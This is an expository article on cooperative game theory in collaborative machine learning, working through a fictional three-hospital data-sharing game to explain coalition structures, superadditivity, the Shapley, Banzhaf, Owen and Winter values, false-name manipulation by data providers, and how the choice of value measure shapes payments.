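# Coalitions, Coalition Structures and Characteristic Functions in Multi-Party Machine Learning

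## Coalitions, coalition structures and characteristic functions

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve by acting together and how they might share the result. One of its newer applications is multi-party machine learning, in which several organisations train a model using data or computing power that none of them has alone. *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning* (Chen, 2020) gives a typical example. A government health agency wants hospitals to build a tumour detector from their patients' MRI scans. A single hospital may have too few scans to build a good one, so the agency would like all the hospitals to pool theirs. But each hospital will compare what it gets from the full pool with what it could get alone or with a few partners. Predicting or arranging the collaboration therefore requires knowing what every possible group of hospitals could achieve.

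The tools for this date from the mid-twentieth century. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) described games by a value for each group of players. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the book's publication as the usual birth date of game theory as a whole. Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (1953) adopted their theory up to those group values and added a way to assign a single number to each player's position. Some solution concepts of the 1960s allowed players to split into several groups instead of forming one, but Shapley's did not. Aumann and Dreze (1974), in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, called this difference a historical accident and removed it.

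### Parties, coalitions and outcomes

The players of the game are the parties, which are the organisations or people that bring data or computing power to a collaboration. N is the set of all parties, and n is their number. A coalition is any subset of N with at least one party, and N itself is the grand coalition. A coalition structure divides the parties into coalitions so that each party belongs to exactly one. A party that works alone is a coalition of one.

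The characteristic function v assigns each coalition S a number v(S), with v of the empty coalition equal to 0. Classically, v(S) is what the members of S can secure by themselves. In machine learning, these numbers are not given in advance for parties such as hospitals, so v must be defined. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, gave a definition that later work has kept. Each party owns a dataset, the members of a coalition pool theirs, and v(S) is the value of the pooled data, which is high when the data can train a good model. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, use the same construction, applying a utility function to the union of the members' datasets. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) explicitly follows Sim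 and colleagues and mentions accuracy as one possible value.

Sim and colleagues assume honest parties and a trusted central party that collects the data, measures its value and gives each party a trained model. The central party can train a model on the datasets of any coalition's members, so it can compute v(S) even for a coalition that will never form. But those members may lack the engineers or the legal permission to build the same model themselves. In that case v(S) overstates what they can secure on their own, and any argument about who would leave has to allow for that. The coalition values also depend on the particular datasets the parties hold. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) treats each party's dataset as one sample from an underlying distribution, so a fresh sample would give different coalition values and therefore a different game.

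As Serrano points out, a characteristic function specifies what a coalition can achieve but not the choices by which its members achieve it. It also makes v(S) depend only on S. Payne and Riley (2026), in *From Necklaces to Coalitions*, contrast this with partition function games, in which a coalition's value also depends on how the outsiders group themselves. This may be the case when the parties compete with one another.

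An outcome of the game consists of a coalition structure and a payoff vector (x₁, …, xₙ), which lists one payoff for each party. Chen requires the payoffs within each coalition to add up to no more than the coalition's value. Aumann and Dreze require equality, so each coalition pays out exactly what it makes and no money passes between coalitions. A proposal that names only the payoffs, or only the groups, is therefore incomplete. For example, a payoff of 4 to B may be feasible if B works alone but impossible if B belongs to a coalition that has promised its whole value to other members.

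Adding payoffs in this way assumes that parties can transfer value to each other one for one. Shapley inherited this assumption from von Neumann and Morgenstern and listed it at the start of the 1953 paper. Unlike money, a trained model does not satisfy it, because copying the model takes almost no resources and every party can have a complete copy.

### Three hospitals

A small fictional example makes the definitions concrete. Hospitals A and B treat similar patients, so their records overlap heavily in what a model can learn from them. Hospital C treats a different population and has somewhat weaker data of its own. Three parties can form seven coalitions, with these values:

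| Coalition | Value v |
|---|---|
| {A} | 4 |
| {B} | 4 |
| {C} | 3 |
| {A,B} | 5 |
| {A,C} | 7.5 |
| {B,C} | 7.5 |
| {A,B,C} | 8.5 |

The numbers are invented and have no unit. Adding B's records to A's raises the value only from 4 to 5, because most of what can be learned from B's records can already be learned from A's. Adding C's records to A's raises it from 4 to 7.5, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, 4 and 3, as if each dataset made the other a little easier to learn from.

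Payne and Riley list the five coalition structures possible with three players: all three together, each of the three possible pairs with the remaining player alone, and all three apart. Since a coalition's value does not depend on the players outside it, the value of a structure is the sum of the values of its coalitions.

| Coalition structure | Total v |
|---|---|
| {A,B,C} | 8.5 |
| {A,B}, {C} | 5 + 3 = 8 |
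| {A,C}, {B} | 7.5 + 4 = 11.5 |
| {B,C}, {A} | 7.5 + 4 = 11.5 |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 |

One possible outcome is the structure {A,C}, {B} with payoffs of 4.2 to A, 4 to B and 3.3 to C. A and C split the 7.5 they make together, and B keeps the 4 it makes alone. Listing every coalition is easy with three parties, but n parties can form 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, which is more than a billion for thirty hospitals.

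### Five properties of a characteristic function

Much of what one can prove about a game depends on how v behaves as coalitions grow. The basic quantity is the marginal contribution of party i to a coalition S that does not contain it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). For the three hospitals there are twelve of these, four for each party:

| Joining party | Joins nobody | Joins one other | Joins the remaining other | Joins both others |
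|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 (to B) | 4.5 (to C) | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 (to A) | 4.5 (to C) | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3.5 (to A) | 3.5 (to B) | 3.5 |

A game is monotone if v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever S is a subset of T, or equivalently if no marginal contribution is negative. All twelve entries are positive, so the hospital game is monotone. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*, assume monotonicity throughout, reasoning that more information does not lower a dataset's value. Monotonicity is a theorem of information theory for the measure that Sim and colleagues use, the reduction in uncertainty about a model's parameters. For other measures, it is an assumption about how training behaves, and it needs to be checked.

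Superadditivity concerns whole coalitions that merge. The condition is v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for every two coalitions S and T with no member in common. A game is subadditive if the inequality runs the other way for all such pairs. The hospitals offer six pairs to test:

| Merger | Value apart | Value merged | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| A with C | 7 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
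| B with C | 7 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| {A,B} with C | 8 | 8.5 | +0.5 |
| {A,C} with B | 11.5 | 8.5 | −3 |
| {B,C} with A | 11.5 | 8.5 | −3 |

The losses rule out superadditivity, since v(AB) = 5 is less than 4 + 4, and the gains rule out subadditivity. Monotonicity does not imply superadditivity because it guarantees only that A and B together do at least as well as the better of the two, not that they match the sum of their separate values.

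The classical literature mostly assumes superadditivity. Filter and colleagues argue that pooled data often behave differently, because a large coalition may already hold most of what a newcomer brings, and that subadditive games fit this situation better. Their motivating case suggests that this may not always hold. Libraries and archives that pool digitised manuscripts gain little from more of the same hand, but can gain much from a collection in an under-represented script or language. A real collaboration can include both pairs with similar data and pairs with different data, which is why the hospital game includes A and B as well as C.

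The last two properties compare marginal contributions directly. Take a coalition S, a larger coalition T that contains it, and a party i outside both. A game is submodular if

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

for every such choice, so that a party adds less, or at least no more, to the larger group. It is convex if the inequality always runs the other way. Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*, write convexity in an equivalent form, v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for any two coalitions, overlapping or not.

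Hospital A adds 4 on its own, 4.5 when it joins C, and only 1 when it joins B. The game is not submodular because A's contribution can rise as the coalition it joins grows, and it is not convex because that contribution can also fall.

These conditions are stronger than the ones about mergers. If S and T have no member in common, S ∩ T is empty and has value 0, so the convexity inequality becomes the superadditivity inequality. Every convex game is therefore superadditive, and by the same argument every submodular game is subadditive. The converse does not hold. Lee and colleagues describe three players with budgets and an item that any two of them can afford together but none can afford alone. The second player to join a coalition adds the full value of the item, and the third adds nothing. The game is superadditive because no merger loses value, but it is not convex because the third player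 contributes less than the second.

Sim and colleagues' uncertainty measure is submodular if any two parties' datasets are independent given the model's parameters. In that case, C can't add more value to A than C has alone. A and C can therefore be worth more together than the sum of their separate values only if their datasets are dependent or value is measured differently.

### Merging, and why the grand coalition may lose

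In a superadditive game, no coalition structure has a larger total value than the grand coalition. Merging two coalitions S and T changes the total by v(S ∪ T) − v(S) − v(T), since the other coalitions keep their values, and superadditivity ensures that this change is never negative. Any structure with k coalitions becomes the grand coalition after k − 1 mergers, so its total cannot exceed the grand coalition's value. Lee and colleagues give this argument and the reverse one for subadditive games, where splitting a coalition never lowers the total, so the structure in which every party works alone has the largest total.

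The hospital game is neither, so the argument fails partway through. The total is 11 when all three hospitals are separate. Merging A and C raises it to 11.5, and adding B to that coalition lowers it to 8.5. If A and B merge first, the total drops to 8, and adding C raises it only to 8.5. In any order of merging, the total falls by 3 when A and B join the same coalition. The best structures are {{A,C}, {B}} and {{B,C}, {A}}, each with a total of 11.5. Complete separation also has a higher total than the grand coalition.

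Lee and colleagues prove superadditivity for a game in which players pool budgets to buy indivisible items. A merged coalition can carry out the best plan of each of its two halves, so its value is at least the sum of theirs. When Lee and colleagues cap how much of a common item the merged group may use, it may no longer be able to carry out both plans. Superadditivity can then fail, meaning that a merger can destroy value.

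Something similar happens with A and B. If they merged but each kept using its old model, neither would lose anything, and it would be natural to credit the pair with 8. The table gives 5 because v(AB) is the value of one model, trained on both sets of records and counted once. The shortfall therefore comes from what the modeller chose to count. Lee and colleagues point out more generally that assigning a value to a coalition is a modelling decision, and that whether the grand coalition is the best structure can depend on that decision.

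Aumann and Dreze give more ordinary reasons why a game may not be superadditive. Acting together may be costly or illegal. Sharing the proceeds may also change how people behave. For example, two farmers who merge their farms and split the income may each work less carefully, and lose more that way than they gain from a better division of labour. To deal with such games mathematically, Aumann and Dreze use the superadditive cover, a second game in which each coalition's value is the largest total its members could reach by dividing themselves into groups in any way. In the cover of the hospital game, {A,B} is worth 8 and the grand coalition 11.5, and the other five values are unchanged. Aumann and Dreze call a coalition structure efficient if its total in the original game equals the cover's value for N. The grand coalition of the three hospitals falls short of that value by 3. When the grand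 coalition falls short, Aumann and Dreze expect some other structure to form, though not necessarily an efficient one, because the obstacles that made the game non-superadditive may also keep the parties from finding the best division.

Submodular games are subadditive, so under Sim and colleagues' measure the total of v over coalitions is largest when nobody shares data. They still aim for the grand coalition, because the largest pool of data trains the most valuable model. They reward the parties with models, which the centre can copy, so they do not want to maximise a sum that counts each coalition's model only once. The total of v is the right quantity to maximise when the parties have a fixed amount of money, or something like it, to divide.

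Even in a superadditive game, the coalition structure with the largest total value may not be the one that forms. Aumann and Dreze credit the game theorist Michael Maschler with an example of three identical players in which a single player is worth 0, any pair 8 and all three 9. If two players meet without the third, they can take 4 each immediately. Inviting the third would probably lead to an equal split of 9, or 3 each, and even offering the newcomer half a unit would reopen the whole negotiation. So the pair forms, and the three players get a total of 8 instead of 9. Coalition structures can also reflect considerations that v does not include. Aumann and Dreze give the example of the academic world's division into countries. Many professors could earn more abroad but stay at home for personal reasons, while still citing the foreign salary when they negotiate their own.

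### The Shapley value

Given v, the Shapley value assigns each party a share of the grand coalition's value based on its marginal contributions. If the parties join one after another, each party's marginal contribution is the value it adds when it joins. The Shapley value φᵢ of party i is its average marginal contribution over all n! possible orders, weighted equally.

Many orders put the same parties ahead of i, and it makes no difference in which sequence they arrived. Grouping those orders together gives the usual formula, in which the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one:

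φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of parties in S. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders and the parties after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the first bracket is the probability that exactly the parties in S are present when i joins. With three parties, this probability is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single other party and 1/3 for the pair of other parties.

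The three hospitals have six joining orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| C, A, B | 4.5 | 1 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Sum | 15.5 | 15.5 | 20 |
| Average | 2.58 | 2.58 | 3.33 |

In each row the three contributions add up to 8.5, the value of the grand coalition, so their averages do too. C has the weakest data but receives the largest share, because A and B each lose most of their contribution when the other arrives first, while C adds at least 3 in every order.

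Two cruder rules show why the averaging is useful. The first rewards each party by the value of its own data, which gives 4, 4 and 3 and ranks C last. The second rewards each party by what the grand coalition would lose if that party left, which gives 1, 1 and 3.5. A and B receive little under the second rule because each can substitute for the other. Sim and colleagues reject both rules because neither accounts for what a party adds to coalitions of intermediate size. If C's records became more useful to A, so that v(AC) rose and every other value stayed the same, C would receive nothing extra under either rule, but its Shapley value would rise by a sixth of the increase.

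Shapley did not start from joining orders. The 1953 argument lays down conditions that a division ought to satisfy and then proves that only one division satisfies them. Modern accounts such as Serrano's use four:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
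- Additivity: for two games v and w with the same parties, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

Shapley needed only three axioms, because one of them covers both efficiency and null players. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry states the efficiency axiom for any coalition T such that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, meaning that parties outside T never affect a coalition's value. The members of T must receive v(T) between them. Setting T = N gives ordinary efficiency. If party i is a null player, T can also be N without i. Both groups then receive the same total, so i's payoff must be 0.

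Aumann and Dreze prove uniqueness using unanimity games. The unanimity game of a coalition T gives the value 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other. In a unanimity game multiplied by a number α, the axioms determine every payoff. Parties outside T are null players and get nothing, while the members of T are interchangeable, so by efficiency they share α equally. Every characteristic function can be written in exactly one way as a sum of multiples of unanimity games, so additivity determines its payoffs too.

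For the hospitals, the multipliers, which economists call Harsanyi dividends, are 4 for A, 4 for B, 3 for C, −3 for the pair {A,B}, +0.5 for each of the pairs {A,C} and {B,C}, and −0.5 for all three together. Each dividend is a coalition's value minus the total dividends of the smaller groups inside it. Hospital A's share is its own 4, minus half of the 3 that it and B lose through overlap, plus half of the 0.5 that it gains with C, minus a third of the 0.5 deducted for all three together. The total is 4 − 1.5 + 0.25 − 0.17 = 2.58, the same figure as the joining orders gave. A's share is low almost entirely because of its overlap with B.

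The axioms are not equally persuasive as principles of fairness. Few would dispute symmetry, but Serrano finds the least ethical content in additivity and regards it as a mathematical convenience. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that additivity and the null-player condition can both be replaced by the requirement that a party's payoff depend only on its own marginal contributions. The Shapley value is the only solution that satisfies this requirement together with efficiency and symmetry. Someone who rejects the Shapley value for data sharing therefore has to reject at least one of these three conditions, which are more basic than additivity.

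Efficiency is the obvious axiom to question in the hospital game. Serrano warns that it amounts to economic efficiency only in superadditive games, because in other games another coalition structure may produce a higher total. Here the Shapley value divides the 8.5 that the grand coalition makes, although 11.5 was available. A and B each receive 2.58, but either could get 4 by working alone. The figures are a sound account of how much each hospital contributes to the joint model, but A and B would have no reason to accept them as payment. The standard way to make this objection precise is the core, the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving.

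Aumann and Dreze's extension applies the same idea to any structure the parties might choose. It keeps the four axioms with two changes: each coalition in the structure must divide its own value among its members, and symmetry applies only to exchanges of parties that leave the structure unchanged. Again, exactly one solution satisfies the axioms. It gives each party its ordinary Shapley value within its own coalition, as though the other parties did not exist. In the structure {A,C}, {B}, hospital B receives 4. A adds 4 if it comes before C and 4.5 if it comes after, so it receives 4.25, and C receives the remaining 3.25.

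All three now do at least as well as they would alone, and the full 11.5 is used. But A and B no longer receive the same payoff, although their positions in v are identical, because swapping them would change the coalition structure and so the weaker symmetry condition does not apply. The calculation also leaves out opportunities outside the coalition, as Aumann and Dreze point out. Hospital B could offer C 3.4 to change partners and keep 4.1, and both would be better off.

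## Deciding who the players are

The hospital game has three players because the example treats each hospital as one party. The players could be defined differently for the same records. Each patient's scan could be a player, making thousands of players, or A and B could belong to one hospital group that negotiates for both, leaving two. A given pool of records has the same value in all these games, but the players' marginal contributions differ, and so do the shares that depend on them.

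### Records or datasets

*Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (Chi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of the Shapley value for training data to Ghorbani and Zou's Data Shapley (2019). Data Shapley is a form of data valuation, in which each training example is a player and a coalition's value is the performance of a model trained on its examples. In dataset valuation, each owner is a player, and all its data enter or leave a coalition together. Tamine and colleagues describe data valuation as the special case of dataset valuation in which each owner has one data point. The Shapley value's axioms and formula therefore apply to both, but the payments can differ even when the data are the same.

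Suppose a model is worth 6 if trained on one record, 8 on any two, and 9 on all three. Party P owns two of the records and Q owns the third. If the records are the players, each gets 3 by symmetry, so P receives 6 and Q receives 3. If the parties are the players, P adds 8 when it joins first and 3 when it joins second, an average of 5.5, and Q gets the remaining 3.5. P can therefore raise its share from 5.5 to 6 by registering its two records under separate names, without adding any data.

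In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a shell company attack. They prove that the attacker gains on average when all records are independent draws from one distribution and the learning curve has a positive third difference, meaning that marginal contributions fall by less and less as the pool grows. In the example they are 6, 2 and 1, so they fall by 4 and then by 1. Their remedy is to compute Shapley values for individual records and give each owner the sum. They show that no other rule satisfies record-level versions of Shapley's axioms together with a new one, faithfulness, under which a group's value can't depend on how the rest of the data are grouped.

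The remedy adds coalitions of one or two records to the calculation, and Lee, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some models, such as large language models, produce nothing meaningful from so little data. It also leaves open whether the parties will cooperate, because a record cannot negotiate or withdraw, and P's decision to stay depends on the coalitions that P and other owners can form. When the question is who will join, the players should be the parties that can refuse. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, define the players this way for collaborations among a few hospitals or companies, and don't compare their method with those that value single data points.

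Results also depend on the number of players. Tamine and colleagues keep one owner's dataset fixed and add owners drawn independently from a common population. They assume that value depends smoothly on the mix of data in the pool. When the fixed owner joins k others, it shifts that mix by an amount roughly proportional to 1/k. The Shapley value averages over all coalition sizes, so with I owners it shrinks at the rate (log I)/I. The constant multiplying this rate depends on the dataset's relative size and on how far it differs from the population in ways that matter to the model. This approximation is useful for thousands of contributors but not for three hospitals, because one or two hospitals are not a representative sample of a population.

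### One party under two names

A party can also change the set of players by registering more than once. Suppose two parties hold identical data and any non-empty coalition is worth 1. Whoever joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one of them registers a copy of its data under a second name, there are three identical players with 1/3 each. The party with two names collects 2/3 and the honest party's share falls to 1/3, although the model is no better.

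Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, generalise the example, assuming that a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already contains the original or another copy. In a submodular game, the cheat's total Shapley value then never falls when it adds a copy, and approaches v({i}), the value of the cheat's data alone, as it adds more. The more names a party has, the earlier the first of them tends to arrive, and early arrivals contribute most.

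The three-hospital game is not submodular, but hospital A still gains from copying. A contributes 4 on its own, 2.75 on average when it joins one other hospital, and 1 when it joins both. With one name, each figure has a weight of 1/3, so A's total is 2.58. With two names, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and A's total rises to 3.08. B, whose data overlap with A's, drops from 2.58 to 2.04, while C gains slightly. As A adds more names, its total approaches 4.

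A party can cheat without copying any data, by splitting what it has between two names. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, start from two parties whose data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so the Shapley value gives each 1/2. If one party splits its dataset into two halves that are useless without each other, the game has three players, all indispensable, and the party behind two of them receives 2/3. So no mechanism can give every registered name its exact Shapley value and also ensure that nobody gains by splitting.

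In the identical-data example, any rule that pays out the full value and treats identical players alike must give 1/2 each to two players and 1/3 each to three. A rule can therefore prevent the cheat's gain only by giving up one of those two properties. Otherwise, the organiser has to find out who is behind the names.

Han and colleagues study two rules that give up full payment. The Banzhaf value is a party's average marginal contribution over all coalitions of the others, with equal weight on each coalition. Their own Robust Shapley value reduces the weight that the ordinary Shapley value puts on small coalitions. In the identical-data example, the three rules pay as follows:

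| Rule | Each party, one name each | Cheat with two names | Honest party after the cheat | Left unpaid after the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Robust Shapley | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Under the Banzhaf value, a first copy leaves the cheat's total unchanged and further copies reduce it. Under the Robust Shapley value, even the first copy reduces it. But under both rules the honest party loses at least half its pay, and part of the value goes to nobody. If the organiser scales the Banzhaf payments up to distribute the full amount, each of the three names gets 1/3, so the cheat again receives 2/3. Both rules also pay an honest newcomer the same as a cheat's copy, so three separate hospitals with identical data would receive only 1/6 each under the Robust Shapley value.

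Burnat and Davidson instead propose a mechanism that finds the copies. It links pieces of data that look alike or have the same recorded source and replaces each linked cluster with a standard representative. It then computes Shapley values for the clusters and divides each cluster's pay among the names that contributed to it. They tested this on a simulated classification task with eight providers of 60 examples each. A provider that combined false names with exact duplicates received 1.74 times what it would have received honestly under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times with clustering.

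Clustering did not help when the provider divided its examples among three names without copying any, because the names then held no matching examples. The provider received 1.60 times its honest pay under the ordinary Shapley value and 1.61 times with clustering. Only a version that was given the true owners brought the figure down to 1.00. The similarity threshold also needs tuning for each kind of data. Thresholds of 0.90 and above worked for a set of photographs, while news texts needed a threshold of 0.90 or lower to catch near-duplicates. If the threshold is too loose, the mechanism merges honest providers, which in the simulated task made splitting more profitable than with no defence.

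Even perfect clustering does not solve the problem in the identical-data example. It puts all three names in one cluster worth 1, and dividing that value equally among them again gives the cheat 2/3. Restoring the original 1/2 requires knowing that two of the names have the same owner.

Finding out who the players are may be easy when there are only a handful of organisations. Sim, Fan and colleagues assume that each source submits one dataset, and suggest checking identities through business registration numbers. This check is probably the most practical defence for hospitals, and it doesn't require changing the payment rule. It is less decisive when a hospital group has several registered subsidiaries, each with its own patients, because the parties then have to agree whether the group counts as one player or several.

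### Blocs that form in advance

A middle course is to keep the subsidiaries as separate players but recognise that they negotiate together. Aumann and Dreze's coalition structures do not fit this case, because they let no value pass between coalitions. In 1977 Guillermo Owen kept the division of players into groups, known as a priori unions, but assumed that the unions would then form the grand coalition. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) gives the formula for Owen's value, which amounts to averaging a player's marginal contributions over only those joining orders in which the members of each union arrive consecutively.

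If hospitals A and B form a union, C can no longer arrive between them, so four of the six joining orders remain:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| C, A, B | 4.5 | 1 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Average | 2.625 | 2.625 | 3.25 |

The union receives 5.25, slightly more than the 5.17 that A and B receive as independent players. Treating the union as a single player gives the same total, the average of the 5 it adds if it joins before C and the 5.5 it adds if it joins after. He and colleagues cite a general proof that a union's total under the Owen value always equals its Shapley value in the game whose players are the unions. An organiser who pays each hospital group a lump sum can therefore use the ordinary Shapley value, with groups as players. The organiser needs the Owen value when they must also set each member's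 share within the group.

Some collaborations have more than one layer, as when hospitals belong to regional networks and the networks belong to national consortia that negotiate with each other. Winter (1989), in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation*, extended the Shapley value, and Aumann and Dreze's and Owen's versions of it, to such cases. A levels structure is a sequence of coalition structures, each formed by merging whole coalitions from the one before. Patil and Främling (2023), in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, illustrate levels structures with a university that groups lecturers into departments and departments into faculties. They also give a six-player example with three pairs, two of which join into a group of four. If the players are hospitals, the pairs could be regional networks and the group of four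 a national consortium.

Winter's value averages over the joining orders that keep every group together at every level. In the six-player example, 32 of the 720 orders qualify, because either order is allowed for the two top-level groups, the two pairs inside the group of four, and the two members of each of the three pairs.

These constraints should describe commitments that exist. A hospital network is a union if it signs for its members and divides the proceeds among them. Sharing a logo or a region does not make hospitals a union if each can sign or withdraw on its own, and treating them as one would change the payments even though the hospitals' options stay the same.

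### Different information about the same people

So far, each party has brought complete records of different people, but parties can also hold different information about the same people. Tamine and colleagues point out that in online advertising, retailers may have complementary data on the same users' browsing and purchases. Pooling such data means matching each person's records and adding columns rather than rows.

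To train a model that predicts diagnoses, somebody must supply known diagnoses as labels. Suppose a hospital has these labels and some measurements, while a pharmacy and an insurer hold other facts about the same patients. The hospital's data are worth 4 alone, 6 with either partner's and 7 with both. The pharmacy and the insurer can't train the model without the hospital, so their data are worth 0, separately or together. The hospital is what He and colleagues call a necessary player, meaning that every coalition without it has value 0.

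The Shapley value gives the hospital 5.67 and the other two 0.67 each. The pharmacy and the insurer receive so little because they contribute nothing in any order where they arrive before the hospital. Chi and colleagues handle a similar dependence differently, in a network where unlabelled items help the model only through the labelled items they are connected to. They exclude every joining order in which an item arrives before the labelled item it depends on. Applying the same rule here would put the hospital first in every order, giving it 4 and the others 1.5 each. In the excluded orders, the hospital gets credit for making its partners' data usable, so excluding them amounts to deciding that it deserves no such credit.

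The zeros also depend on the task. The pharmacy's data cannot train a diagnostic model but may be valuable for forecasting drug sales. Because columns are often useful only in combination, a party that holds several may gain by splitting them between two names, as in Burnat and Davidson's example.

### Terms of joining and staying out

Even when the players are fixed, the value of A and C together is undefined until the parties agree on what joining involves. An agreement should say which records each party must provide, whether it may clean or select them first, and whether it hands over the records themselves. Sim, Fan and colleagues define a party's true dataset as the one that captures everything it knows beyond what the central party knows. This may differ from the raw files, because the party may have corrected outliers or added altered copies of images. Their method also requires the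 parties to agree on the type of model, initial beliefs about its parameters, and how each dataset relates to those parameters. A firm whose house prices are noisier than the others' can then declare the noise instead of altering its data to match.

The agreement also has to specify who trains the model. One central party may collect all the records, or the parties may use federated learning, in which they keep their records and send only updates to a shared model. The updates can't contain more information than the records, so the same coalition may have a lower value under federated learning. If some parties contribute computing power instead of data, their commitment needs a separate definition.

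Finally, the parties need to know what each of them gets if it stays out. Filter and colleagues take it as an axiom that a party outside the coalition receives the value of its own data. They mention that outsiders could instead be assigned 0, which suits a mechanism that deals only with participants, but they prefer to account for everyone's outcome. Neither value is right for every party. A hospital that can buy a commercial model has an outside option that may depend little on its own records, and a hospital whose rivals join without it may end up worse off than before.

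Hospital A's stand-alone value of 4 is a reason to refuse the Shapley payment of 2.58 only if A can train a model on its own records. If A has no engineers and no other supplier, it would get nothing by staying out, and 2.58 would be a good offer.

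## Choosing what a coalition's value measures

The values in the hospital game are invented, but for real hospitals someone has to decide what makes one model better than another and how to express the difference as a number. This choice affects the payments, and it can also change the type of game, since the same data can produce a subadditive game under one measure and a superadditive game under another.

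Most proposals use one of five kinds of measure:

| Measure | What the parties must agree on | What raises the value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or loss on test cases | The test cases and a scoring rule | Good predictions for those cases | The cases may suit some parties better than others |
| Money the model earns | Prices, costs and likely customers | Profitable predictions | Income is hard to forecast |
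| Information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters | A probabilistic model and prior beliefs | Data that narrow down the parameters | Wrong data can narrow them down too |
| Fisher information, the precision with which data can determine the parameters | A probabilistic model | More records and less noise | No deduction for overlap |
| Volume or diversity, the spread of the records | The features and how to prepare them | Varied records | No check on whether the labels are right |

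### Accuracy on shared test cases

*From Points to Coalitions* (2025) gives the usual definition of a coalition's value. An algorithm trains a model on the data of coalition S, and v(S) is the model's score on a fixed validation set (cases with known answers kept out of training). The score may be accuracy, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) or the negative of a loss (a penalty for wrong predictions).

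Validation accuracy has the advantage of measuring how well the model does what the parties want it for. Sim and colleagues use information gain instead, but say they would prefer validation accuracy if all the parties could agree on a validation set, which they think is unlikely. In their example, two private hospitals pool data to predict diabetes. One mainly wants accurate predictions for women and the other for young patients, so the central party has no obviously neutral mix of patients to test on.

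The mix of patients in the validation set can decide which hospital appears to have the better data. Suppose one hospital's model is right for 90% of older patients and 70% of younger ones, while another's is right for 70% and 85%. If four-fifths of the validation cases are older patients, the first model scores 86% and the second 73%. If four-fifths are younger, the scores are 74% and 82%. The hospitals could score every coalition on each age group, but a characteristic function assigns each coalition only one value. Combining the two scores requires weights, which the hospitals would have the same reasons to dispute as the mix.

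Sim and colleagues tested how much the choice of validation set matters by dividing datasets among parties in five ways and valuing each division on ten validation sets. The parties' shares varied widely from one validation set to another. Parties whose data differed greatly from the validation cases received much lower values. A validation set drawn only from A's and B's patients would therefore probably undervalue hospital C.

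Even if the parties agree on the population, errors in the validation set can distort the results. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the validation cases, as an organiser might do to protect privacy, but not to the training data. They used a classifier that labels each case according to the most similar training records. The noise changed which records were most similar, and the records' Shapley values moved towards zero. The paper proposes a correction that largely restores the original spread of values, but it uses values computed on the clean validation set, so an organiser who never had a clean set cannot use it.

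Some newer methods still need clean test cases. *CAVA* (2026) values training records labelled only with a class they do not belong to, but it assumes a small, correctly labelled validation set. *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set* avoids the need for a separate set by using cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the available data for testing. But if the test cases come from the parties' pooled records, the party with the most records has the most influence over the test.

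The choice of scoring rule can also change the rankings. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, ranked training records by Shapley value under two rules, accuracy and the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.95 for one medical dataset, −0.19 for data on Titanic passengers and −0.47 for a credit dataset. With the Banzhaf value, it was 0.94 for the Titanic data and 0.87 for the credit data. The Banzhaf rankings were more stable on seven of the eight datasets, but on the eighth their correlation was 0.40, against 0.67 for the Shapley value. Rankings of whole hospitals may vary less, since each hospital's value reflects many records.

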